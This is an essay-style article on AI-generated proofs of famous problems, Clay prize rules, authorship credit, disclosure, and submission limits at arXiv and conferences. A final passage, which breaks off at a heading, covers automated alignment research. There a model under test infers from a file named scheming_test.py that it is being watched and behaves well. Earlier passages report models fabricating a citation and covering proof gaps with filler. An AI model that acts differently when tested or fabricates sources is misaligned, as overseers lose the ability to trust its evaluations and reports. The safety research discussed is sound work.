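Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs that let through the same false step. That would be an extraordinary coincidence, since the programs share no code and are mostly written in different programming languages. A few assumptions would remain no matter how many checkers were used.

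One assumption is that Mathlib's definitions mean what mathematicians take them to mean. People have read the definitions, used them in other theorems and derived Robin's inequality from the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so a mistake in them is also very unlikely.

Another assumption is that Lean's logic is consistent. If its rules allowed someone to prove a contradiction, every correctly written checker would accept the proof. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate a logic like Lean's into ordinary set theory with some additional, very large infinite sets. Con-leche's theorem likewise holds only if the set theory behind it is consistent. Mathematicians cannot prove this without assuming something stronger, but if that set theory were inconsistent, many results besides the Riemann hypothesis would be in doubt.

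The check still assumes that the compilers and processors worked correctly and that people reported their results honestly. A random hardware fault could spoil one run, but it is very unlikely to spoil the same step in dozens of runs on different machines.

These checks are a much firmer basis for accepting the proof than one referee's report, since a single referee may take half the paper on trust. But they don't explain how the proof works. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

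### The Jacobian conjecture, refuted by one example

Alpöge had already settled a famous problem with Claude that year, and the answer was easy to check. On 19 July he announced on X that he and Claude Fable 5 had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939.

The conjecture is about maps given by polynomials, such as the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, a combination of derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny area around each point, and here it is 1 everywhere. The map is also reversible, because if it sends a point to (u, v), the point must have been (u − v², v). The map from (x, y) to (x², y) isn't reversible, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both go to (1, 0). Its determinant is 2x, which changes from place to place and is zero along the line x = 0.

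Keller conjectured that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first one. The first map could then never send two different points to the same place. The conjecture is obvious for one variable, because a polynomial whose derivative is constant is a straight line. For more variables, nobody had proved it or found a counterexample.

Alpöge and Claude found an explicit exception. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, the determinant of their map is −2 everywhere, and the map sends three different points to the same place. To check this, a person differentiates the polynomials, works out the determinant and sees whether everything cancels except −2. Then they put the three points into the formulas and compare the results. Standard software can do this routine algebra,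 and nobody needs to know how Claude found the map or trust a long chain of lemmas. Somebody had also checked the result in Lean by the time Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

That week, Buzzard told Roytburg that models couldn't yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because they tended to cover gaps with plausible filler. Four months later, Claude had produced a far longer one, and the kernel would have rejected any filler.

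The difference in checking effort comes mainly from the kind of answer. If the Riemann hypothesis had been false, Alpöge could have published a single zero off the critical line, and others could have confirmed it by computing the zeta function nearby. Because it is true, he needed an argument that covers infinitely many zeros.

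## The Clay prize and a proof that nobody yet understands

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offers a million-dollar prize for each of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. It had awarded neither prize by 4 December 2026. Its rules don't mention AI, and unless it changes them, it can't pay for either result before September 2028.

### How the institute chooses a winner

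The Clay Mathematics Institute does not accept direct submissions for its Millennium prizes. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which contains rules dated September 2018, requires a solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. The two-year wait starts on the day of publication. To judge whether mathematicians generally accept the solution, the institute may look at how many independent papers, books and conferences discuss it and what awards it has won. Then it may convene a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. The institute gives no reasons for its decision and normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years.

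The institute may relax its requirement for a refereed journal if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. After the computer checks of November, they could easily say so about Alpöge's proof. If the institute counted his release of the code as publication, the two-year wait would end on 20 November 2028. If it insists on a journal article, the wait hasn't begun, because nobody has yet written out the whole proof in a form that a referee could read. The exception doesn't remove the wait or the need for general acceptance, though the institute can also change its rules.

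Two proofs are candidates for the Navier–Stokes prize, OpenAI's with an external force and Buckmaster and Alpöge's without one. The institute may divide a prize among several solvers. It also promises to pay special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it, and may name the earlier authors in the citation or give them a share. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose method both teams used for their forced results, are obvious people to consider. If the institute can't settle who deserves the credit, it may award nothing. It would then reconsider only if new information came to light, and after another two years.

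The rules refer to a "person" and to solvers' "heirs", which suggests they were written with human winners in mind. They don't specify whether a company could receive a prize.

"We do not intend to claim the Millennium Prize for this result," OpenAI wrote in September, in a line quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). Nobody can claim the prize, so the statement tells the institute what OpenAI wants, but the decision still rests with the institute. TheHigherGeometer was unimpressed, contrasting OpenAI with senior mathematicians, who often stay away from a problem because a colleague's doctoral student is working on it. OpenAI had heard that someone might have solved a problem, thrown all its efforts at it and then declined the money.

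### Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

The institute has awarded only one Millennium prize, for a proof of the Poincaré conjecture of 1904. The conjecture is that if a three-dimensional space is finite and has no edge, and every loop in it can shrink to a point, then the space is a three-dimensional version of a sphere, however crumpled it may look.

In 1982 the American mathematician Richard Hamilton introduced Ricci flow, a way to smooth out a crumpled space by evening out its curvature, much as the flow of heat evens out temperature. The flow can go wrong when part of the space pinches into a thin neck. Grigori Perelman of St Petersburg showed how to control these pinches, cut them out and let the flow continue. He posted his proof online in three short papers in 2002 and 2003 and never sent them to a journal.

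Three groups of mathematicians spent about three years writing out the details, which filled hundreds of pages. The institute gave Perelman the prize in 2010, more than seven years after his first paper, as Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes. The institute acknowledged that he had built on Hamilton's theory but named him the only winner. Perelman turned down the million dollars. He told a Russian news agency that he considered the decision unjust and Hamilton's contribution no smaller than his own.

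The people who explained the proof also quarrelled over credit. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu presented their 2006 account as a complete proof of the conjecture, and other mathematicians objected that the proof was Perelman's. Cao and Zhu later changed their paper's title and apologised for failing to credit Bruce Kleiner and John Lott for a passage that closely followed their notes.

Alpöge, like Perelman, released a proof outside the journals and left others to write out many of the details. But Perelman understood his own argument and lectured on it, and experts became sure it was right only by filling in the details, which also explained the proof. The institute therefore never had to decide whether to accept a proof that was certainly correct but that nobody could explain.

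### The statements of September and December

On 10 September, two days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledged the excitement about claims to have settled the Navier–Stokes problem and hoped that they would lead to new human understanding. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute called Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous.

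The word "required" is new. The 2018 rules call for correctness and general acceptance but do not mention understanding. The December statement connects understanding to acceptance by referring to "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It acknowledges that the rules were written when computers could check far less, but says their principles remain valid and an unhurried evaluation is still valuable.

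Martin Bridson, the institute's president, was less definite when the BBC asked about giving the prize to someone who had used AI. He said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and added, "The conversations are ongoing. We haven't decided" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

The institute has publicly defended its slow procedure but decided nothing about either prize. It hasn't said whether Lean code can count as a publication, or whether mathematicians could "generally accept" a proof before anyone has explained it. It also hasn't said how it would weigh the contributions of a mathematician, his employer and a model.

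### Does acceptance require understanding?

Few mathematicians doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem. They disagree about how much that achieves.

Based on the checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and congratulated Alpöge. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also expected the proof to stand on the day of its release, because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. Aaronson treated distilling the proof's ideas as a separate task that would take years, according to Torres.

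The standard definition of a proof supports them. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces it to David Hilbert, who about a century ago defined a proof as a list of formal statements. Each must be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "A implies B". The definition does not require anyone to read the proof. But Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, says he knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article written that way.

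A theorem is also useful to people who don't know why it is true. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the proof confirms them all at once (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Gary Miller's 1976 primality test, for example, relies on the generalised hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, if that hypothesis is true, one can tell for certain whether a number n is prime by running a short calculation for each whole number up to 2(log n)². For a 100-digit number, the test takes about 106,000 calculations. Programmers already had other reliable tests, but they can now trust this one without knowing anything about theta lifts.

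The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think this leaves out what makes a proof special. They argue that a proof lets a person believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it, because in principle the person can go through the argument alone. For that, the argument has to be intelligible, and people have to be able to share its ideas. A formal proof can pass every mechanical check without meeting either condition. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they expect the flood of AI formalisations to make mathematicians reconsider whether formal proof should be their ideal. They had already asked in *After Math*, a September 2026 post on Tao's blog, whether AI was "solving" mathematics in the way many people say it has solved chess and Go.

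Lean's defenders have a good answer to the point about taking someone's word, which is that anyone with an ordinary computer can now check the compact edition of the Riemann proof in a few hours. Few people could check a long written proof in a field they don't know, and De Toffoli and Duede themselves accept that mathematicians routinely trust colleagues' results outside their own specialism. Anyone who runs Lean still has to trust the software, but many strangers have tested it.

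A readable proof can also be wrong. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated Alessandro Masullo's rival, human-written argument for the Riemann hypothesis into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

The case for understanding is stronger when it concerns the purpose of mathematics. The Fields medallists declared in September that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. If so, someone who confirms the Riemann hypothesis without learning why it holds has solved the problem but missed most of the understanding that the solution stood for. Tao, who signed the declaration, doesn't dispute that such proofs are correct. In a lecture that summer, quoted by McBurnett, he said that the most valuable part of the process comes when a theorem is "given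 its right proof rather than its first proof".

One reply is that mathematicians can build on a proof before they understand it. McBurnett reports that within ten days of Alpöge's release, the company Axiom had extended the method to zeta functions of whole families of larger number systems, though its result assumes three published theorems. This extension makes it hard to call the original proof a dead end. But it does little to explain why the primes behave as they do, and it may only show that models can reuse proofs that people don't yet understand.

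The two sides could agree on nearly all of this if they used separate words for a theorem that is established and one that people understand. The prize rules make that difficult because they use one word, "acceptance", for both. In 2018 this hardly mattered, since mathematicians seldom trusted a major proof that no experts understood.

### What people could explain by December

Mathematicians quickly worked out the overall shape of Alpöge's argument. Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides it into 14 components, most of which help prove one difficult estimate. The estimate is that, over certain long ranges of x, a weighted sum over the primes up to x never exceeds its expected value by much more than √x.

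To see why this is enough, suppose the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6. The remainder would then swing up and down by an amount growing like x^0.6, and for large x the upward swings would exceed the limit. The same reasoning rules out every zero with real part above ½. The zeros that matter are also symmetric about the line where the real part is ½, so one with real part 0.4 would need a partner with real part 0.6. That partner can't exist, so all of these zeros must lie on the line.

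The estimate is the hard part. It comes from the long chain of theta lifts and several large theories from modern number theory, and nobody had fully explained it in ordinary mathematical prose. Rubinstein put a 164-page guide online the day after the release and expanded it to 265 pages a day later. In it he derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers, but he only reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. He has since added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University wrote a 73-page account that lists the steps he took on trust.

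On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that needs the sum over primes only on average, and only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She also rewrote the difficult estimate in a form that doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates, but she didn't derive the arithmetic bound it needs, so her paper leaves the same gap as Rubinstein's guide. After twelve days, people could explain why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis but not why the estimate is true.

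Tao expected this work to take some time, though he noted that mathematicians at least have a human author to ask. Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument properly and write it up. He hasn't mastered some of the theory involved, so he may be learning it at the same time as other mathematicians.

### Credit for explaining a proof

If the Riemann proof still needs explaining, the people who explain it deserve more than a line in the acknowledgements. Mathematicians have rarely rewarded such work. William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, called it "non-credit-producing". McBurnett reports that Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT argue it should now become the work that earns recognition. Etingof discloses that he has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July.

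Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos about mathematics, makes a more specific proposal in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He wants the profession to define a "motivated explanation" and to give a new and compelling one about as much academic credit as it has given for proving an open problem. He also thinks this would help outsiders see what mathematicians contribute once machines can produce proofs. Committees would find his proposal harder to apply than the present custom, because a dated preprint shows who proved a theorem first, but no similar record shows who explained it best.

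Models are also doing much of the explaining. Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote Rubinstein's guide at his direction, and Claude drafted Adriazola's. Tao has called AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because models dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. A Lean certificate for the theorem doesn't cover explanations of it, so someone who knows the subject has to find the mistakes and decide which ideas matter. That work is the clearest reason to credit Rubinstein or Adriazola for a text that a model drafted.

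The Clay rules provide for people whose ideas came before a solution, but not for those who explain it afterwards. However, if the institute insists on a refereed article and someone other than Alpöge writes the first complete one, that article could become the official solution. Alpöge's code would then be the earlier work, which the institute could reward with a share of the prize or mention in the citation.

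## Naming authors when the main ideas came from AI

Researchers must name authors when they publish a proof that a model found, whereas the Clay Mathematics Institute can wait years before deciding who solved a problem. Two papers that appeared eleven months apart both disclosed how much the models had contributed, but they gave readers different evidence of what the people did.

### Schmitt's blue and brown text

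Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich is the only author of *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (December 2025), which presents a theorem whose proof came from AI models. The paper marks his text with a blue bar or underlining and the models' text in brown.

The theorem is about a space in which each point stands for a surface with g holes and n marked points. Geometers get numbers from this space by dividing its dimension, 3g − 3 + n, among the marked points. Schmitt asked which division gives the largest number. With no holes and six marked points, the dimension is 3. Giving all 3 units to one point produces the number 1, splitting them 2 and 1 produces 3, and giving one unit each to three points produces 6. The paper shows that the most even split always gives the largest number and that giving everything to one point gives the smallest.

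GPT-5 proved the first part by considering two marked points at a time. If they have 3 units between them and the other points have none, the four possible splits give 1, 3, 3 and 1. This list is the same in both directions, and the square of each inner number is at least the product of its neighbours. Any list of positive numbers with these two properties rises to the middle and then falls. So if the two points differ by at least 2 units, moving a unit from the point with more to the point with fewer never lowers the result. Repeating this move leads to the most even split.

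Schmitt left this proof almost untouched so that readers could judge the model's standard for themselves. He corrected one wrong formula in the remarks around it, which Claude had helped to find. Gemini 3 Pro supplied the proof for the smallest number. For a second version of the argument, Claude Code and GPT-5.2 used Lean to formalise the part about lists of numbers in about a day. Schmitt, who had never used Lean, didn't edit any of the code. He wrote the geometric part of that version himself, and Lean has not checked it.

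The colours show who wrote a passage but not who had the idea, so Schmitt gives the history in an appendix. At a hackathon, Claude noticed from some early calculations that spreading the units out seemed to give larger numbers. Schmitt made this into a conjecture, asked colleagues whether anyone had proved it, and submitted it to IMProofBench, a collection of research problems for testing models. Several runs of OpenAI's models found the same strategy. Other models produced false counterexamples, and at least one cited a paper that doesn't exist. The appendix links to many of Schmitt's conversations with the models, so readers can check parts of his account.

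Schmitt proposes that mathematicians who use AI tools add a methodology section with sample prompts, mark the paragraphs that a model contributed substantially to, and tell non-experts how important the result is. Papers involving AI attract attention from outside the field, which gives authors and AI companies a reason to exaggerate. Schmitt calls his own theorem a neat little result on the borderline of what is worth publishing.

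### The spanning tree paper

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If the roads between three towns would cost 1, 2 and 3 million, the tree consists of the two cheaper roads. The new algorithm finds the tree in time proportional to the number of possible links. Karger, Klein and Tarjan achieved this in 1995 with an algorithm that makes random choices, but whether it could be done without random choices had been an open problem for decades.

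The three authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

Readers normally take a name on a paper to mean that this person had some of the ideas, has checked the argument and will answer for it. Khanna, Putterman and Song gave up the claim to the ideas, but they are still staking their reputations on having checked the proof, which is what someone who wants to use the algorithm most needs to know. Their statement about the ideas is fairly believable because they lose credit by making it. Readers have less evidence of how thoroughly they verified the proof.

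Schmitt's colours would not have worked well for this paper. When an author simplifies a model's argument, a single sentence can combine the model's idea with the author's wording or shortcut. Readers would need the model's original proof to see what the human authors had added.

Schmitt asked the question himself and had a model answer it. Liam Price, whose prompt led to the proof on primitive sets, couldn't check what the model gave him and relied on his co-authors to vouch for it. All of these people are listed as authors in the same way, although they did quite different things.

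### Five weeks of work on OpenAI's matrix bound

OpenAI named only itself as the author of its October manuscripts, so no individual had publicly vouched for them. Outside researchers were soon able to vouch for one of the most important manuscripts, on matrix multiplication.

The school method of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger tables lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Doubling n multiplies the work by eight with the school method and by seven with Strassen's. The record before October, an exponent of 2.371177, corresponds to a factor of about 5.17, and OpenAI's bound of 9/4 corresponds to about 4.76.

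OpenAI's 13-page argument is non-constructive, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release. The argument shows that methods with an exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist but doesn't give one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) supplies the missing explicit algorithm, which uses only whole-number arithmetic. The algorithm's hidden constants are too large for practical use.

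OpenAI had proved the bound for complex numbers. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended it to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. They also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give a lower exponent. On 9 November Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, also proved the bound for every field, using a simpler argument that avoids some of OpenAI's abstract methods. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, streamlined the proof, identified the step that was really new and traced its connections to earlier work. Later in November OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent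 of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

These researchers credit the bound to OpenAI. By putting their names on their own proofs, they vouch that they understood the argument well enough to rebuild it. This is better evidence that the argument is correct than several ordinary referees' reports, because a referee can accept a plausible step without working it out, while someone who writes a new proof has to make every step work. The rebuilt proofs share the central idea of the original, so they aren't fully independent, but an error in the details of OpenAI's proof would be unlikely to survive in all of them.

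Li's paper also identifies earlier ideas that the proof relies on, which is part of the work OpenAI put off. The survey likewise names known techniques that the proof uses, including one from Cohn and Umans and one from Strassen.

### Why publishers exclude models

The most explicit definition of authorship comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). It says an author must have contributed substantially to the work's conception, design or data, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. In 2023 the committee added that chatbots should not be authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

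The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all subjects, took the same position that February. It added that a model is not a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. Both committees ask authors to disclose how they used AI. The arXiv rule that kept Matthew Schwartz from listing Claude as a co-author also allows researchers to use AI as a tool.

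Theoretical computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which have similar rules. ITCS, a conference on new ideas in the field, lists only human authors, following the policies of two larger meetings. Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Submission instructions* also rule out AI authors, make the human ones responsible for originality and citations, and strongly encourage a section called "AI Disclosure". The 2027 *Call for Papers* for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, also allows only human authors, but goes further by requiring them to disclose any substantive use of AI. They don't have to mention help with grammar or minor editing.

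All of these rules are based on the idea that an author has to answer for mistakes. A model can reply to questions about a proof, and it may correct an error once somebody points it out. But it doesn't lose a job, a grant or the trust of colleagues if the proof is wrong, and its developer may withdraw it within months.

### Objections to human-only author lists

Because of the rule, the spanning tree paper's author list gives the wrong impression of who had the ideas when read alone. The disclosure corrects this for anyone who opens the paper, but databases, reference lists and CVs usually include only the names, and a hiring committee may see nothing else. The three authors did nothing wrong, since the rules left them no way to list the main source of the ideas as an author.

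The old categories of authorship fit this case badly. The ICMJE requires an author to meet all four of its criteria, and GPT-6.2 Astra fails the one on accountability. The three people meet the one on substantial contribution only if verifying and simplifying a proof counts as conceiving it. On a strict reading it doesn't, and the paper would have no eligible author. The ICMJE's definition doesn't bind computer scientists, however, and STOC's rules would allow such a paper because they require only that authors be human and responsible.

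One remedy is to separate credit from responsibility. Many journals already list who did what, using the 14 roles of a scheme called CRediT, such as "conceptualization" and "validation". A paper could name a model under conceptualization and people under validation, and reserve the author list for those who are responsible for the result. Naming the model that wrote a proof also helps readers know what kinds of mistake to look for.

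Companies can be held to account even if models can't. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day and repaired others, as a responsible author should. So accountability isn't a reason to exclude OpenAI from an author list, though STOC's rule on human authors does exclude it. The best reason to exclude it is that readers can't tell from a company's name whether anyone there has understood the proof.

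When researchers use the same AI model, it is also harder to tell who found something independently. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that in July 2026 an MIT doctoral student and two cryptographers in the University of California system used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to produce two proofs for one problem. When two people reach the same result without contact, colleagues normally credit both with the idea. If both got it from one model, the match mainly shows what the model can do. The groups used the model in different ways, so either may still have contributed something of its own.

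### The Leiden Declaration on credit

In June 2026 a group of mathematicians and scholars from related fields gave a more radical answer in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The declaration grew out of a conference of about 60 people in September 2025, and a smaller working group that included Schmitt spent eight months writing it. Its 4,445 signatories include Peter Scholze, who said in a statement quoted by The Next Web that he thinks about mathematics without AI and generally avoids reading AI-written text.

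According to the declaration, responsibility for correctness and complete citations "remains exclusively with the human authors". The drafters say credit should also go only to people, because AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". They see a model's idea as assembled from the published work of many mathematicians, who should get the credit.

This partly answers the complaint that human-only author lists are misleading. If a model's proof combines the ideas of earlier mathematicians, naming the model as the author would be misleading too. But on this view, most of the people who deserve credit aren't the paper's listed authors. The listed authors would have to find these people themselves, because models often don't cite their sources. The declaration asks authors to search for the work that made a result possible, and to state in the paper when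 they can't attribute it satisfactorily.

The view is harder to defend when a model takes a step that nobody can find in the literature. Human mathematicians also build on thousands of earlier papers, and they still get credit for what they add. Mathematicians have already departed from the declaration, for example by crediting models with solving Erdős problem 1196 and disproving the unit distance conjecture. Schmitt himself names the model that found each proof. One can read his labels as the disclosure that the declaration requires, but disclosure differs little from credit in a paper with one author and two model-written proofs.

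### How far readers can trust a disclosure

A typical disclosure is much vaguer than Schmitt's. *Sparse Matrix Multiplication Exponent 1.5 in the Low-bandwidth Model* (2026) has a paragraph headed "AI Methodology" that lists the models used and says they helped with the design of the algorithm, its proof, the literature search and the text. The authors also used AI to formalise the results in Lean, and they take full responsibility for everything. This meets the usual rules. But a committee judging the authors needs to know whether AI supplied a useful hint or the whole idea, and "assisted with algorithm design" could describe either.

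There is little evidence on whether authors who disclose AI use describe it accurately, but there is more on whether they disclose it at all. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing*, searched about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed any, or about one in a thousand. The use of AI for writing was rising quickly in every discipline they examined. Some of the other authors had nothing to disclose, so the share who should have disclosed AI use and didn't is unknown, but it is unlikely to be small. The study is mainly about help with writing, and authors may be more careful to mention a model that found their proof.

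Even Stephen Hsu, who said openly that the main idea of his physics paper was GPT-5's, left this out of the acknowledgements. A young researcher who needs a job may play down what the model did, while someone who works for an AI company or wants publicity may play it up. Nobody can tell from the finished text how much the model contributed. Complete, dated logs of the conversations would be the best evidence, and Schmitt voluntarily published some of his. But even an honest author with complete logs may not know whether the model took an idea from somebody else's paper.

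### Two papers a month

Disclosure doesn't reduce the number of papers that people have to read. Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and only two more years to nearly double again, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) reports these figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which announces arXiv's new limit. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 requests for help, more than one for every five papers, and arXiv depends on volunteer moderators.

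Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month, including rejected papers, and three under consideration at once. At that rate, one person would need about 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Boboris describes the limits as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having members take turns submitting. It therefore most restricts people who work alone, including amateurs who write with a model and productive researchers without co-authors.

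Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of limiting submissions. Before AI, the time it took to write a paper limited how many were posted, and Avasthi argues that arXiv is now reimposing a limit by rule and setting it to suit its volunteers. In Avasthi's view, human bandwidth now determines how much science enters the record each month, when the amount of science being done should. The post opens by disclosing that Claude organised Avasthi's complaints into a draft, which Avasthi then argued with and revised. The objection is strong if most of the extra papers are good, but if many are not, unlimited posting mainly moves the work of sorting them from moderators to readers.

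So far the limit hasn't reduced the total number of submissions. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4 per cent more than in September, but only about 1 per cent more per day, because October is a day longer. Over the previous two years, the average increase was nearly 3 per cent a month. Growth may have slowed a little, but one month is far too short to tell.

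### Conference limits and author videos

Conferences face the same rise in submissions with a fixed number of reviewers and a deadline. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers therefore expected more papers, more mediocre ones, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results. The 99 members of the programme committee debated the new policies at length and voted for them as experiments.

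Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. The limit applies to every author on a paper, so co-authors can't avoid it by taking turns submitting, as they can at arXiv. Authors are no longer anonymous, partly because the committee thinks they should be willing to stand behind their work. All submissions are public, so reviewers can give them to a model without breaching confidentiality.

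| Where | Limit | Submissions before | Submissions under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Two a month per submitter | 40,363 in September 2026 | 42,152 in October 2026 |
| STOC | Five per author | About 800 in 2025 and in 2026 | 1,665 for 2027 |
| ICLR | 20 per author, one for new authors | About 20,000 for 2026 | About 60,000 for 2027 |

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, counts authors as new if they have never published at a major conference in AI or a neighbouring field. Its submissions tripled in a year despite the limits. Submissions to STOC roughly doubled, to slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had thought reasonable to expect. STOC now has about 17 papers per committee member, and each paper needs more than one reader.

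Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had grown by 50 and 66 per cent earlier in the year. STOC's deadline came later, after models had improved, so its faster growth doesn't show that its limit failed. Most authors never write five papers for one conference, so the limit restrains only a few very productive people. It doesn't stop a large number of newcomers from submitting one paper each, which ICLR's rule for new authors is meant to restrain.

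STOC's other experiment tests whether authors understand what they have submitted. Each paper needed a recorded talk of 20 to 30 minutes by 16 November, with at least one author visibly presenting. Authors could use AI for the slides and the editing but not for the presentation itself. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

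If every paper came with a video, the committee received between 555 and 833 hours of talks. Reviewers will probably watch them mainly when they suspect that the authors don't understand the work, which is one of the uses the organisers had in mind. A talk can expose someone who has no idea what the proof does. But a person can also rehearse a script that a model wrote, and although the organisers feared that speakers would be unable to answer questions, reviewers can't question a recording. The rule also penalises people who understand their work well but present it badly. STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so nobody can yet say how many rejections the videos led to.

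### Three recent papers per candidate

Conference papers matter to young researchers largely because universities count them. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty is therefore urging hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones. The group also urges committees to test how well the candidate understands these works.

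If committees considered only three recent papers from each candidate, candidates would have a reason to spend their time understanding three results thoroughly, and less reason to send conferences everything a model produced. Committees would also have few enough papers to actually read them.

The date favors older researchers. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2024 can present every paper they wrote before July 2026, when a long list was better evidence of a person's own work. A student who began in 2025 may have hardly any from that period and will compete on three papers, and a committee may wonder how much a model contributed to each. Much would then depend on the interview, where the committee can ask why a step is necessary or what happens without one of the assumptions. A candidate who, like Khanna, Putterman and Song, had verified and simplified a model's proof could answer such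 questions well without having had the original idea.

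## Undetected errors when AI agents do AI research

A mathematician can check a machine-written proof one step at a time, and if the proof is in Lean, Lean's kernel has already done so. AI research has no such check. A typical claim, such as "this way of training a model makes it more honest", depends on a choice of data, a way to measure honesty, some training runs and a judgement about what the scores mean. A computer can confirm that the code ran and the averages are right, but no kernel can check whether the test measured honesty.

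### Safety findings that shape the next model

Alignment research tries to make AI models reliably do what people intend. A leading plan is to give a growing share of this research to agents, which are models that work through many steps by themselves. Each model would help establish whether the next is safe to release. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could go badly wrong even if no model tries to sabotage the work. If a flawed study makes an unsafe model look safe, developers may release that model and then use it to assess the next one.

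Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Proving a theorem is crisp because experts agree on whether someone has done it, whereas deciding what an experiment implies is fuzzy. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as judging whether a photo contains a bus, but make systematic errors on others. Alignment research has many tasks that people misjudge in this way, because nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to measure a substitute, such as the model's answers on an honesty test, then decide how much it reveals.

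A small mistake can spoil a test for hidden goals in an AI model. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves such a test in a file called scheming_test.py. The model under test could infer from the file name that it was being tested and behave well. A human reviewer might never look for this mistake because a human researcher would be unlikely to make it.

Other sciences correct bad judgements by testing them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on such tests, since they might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous model. Their worry is mainly about future systems, and they accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to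 catch.

### Is checking easier than producing?

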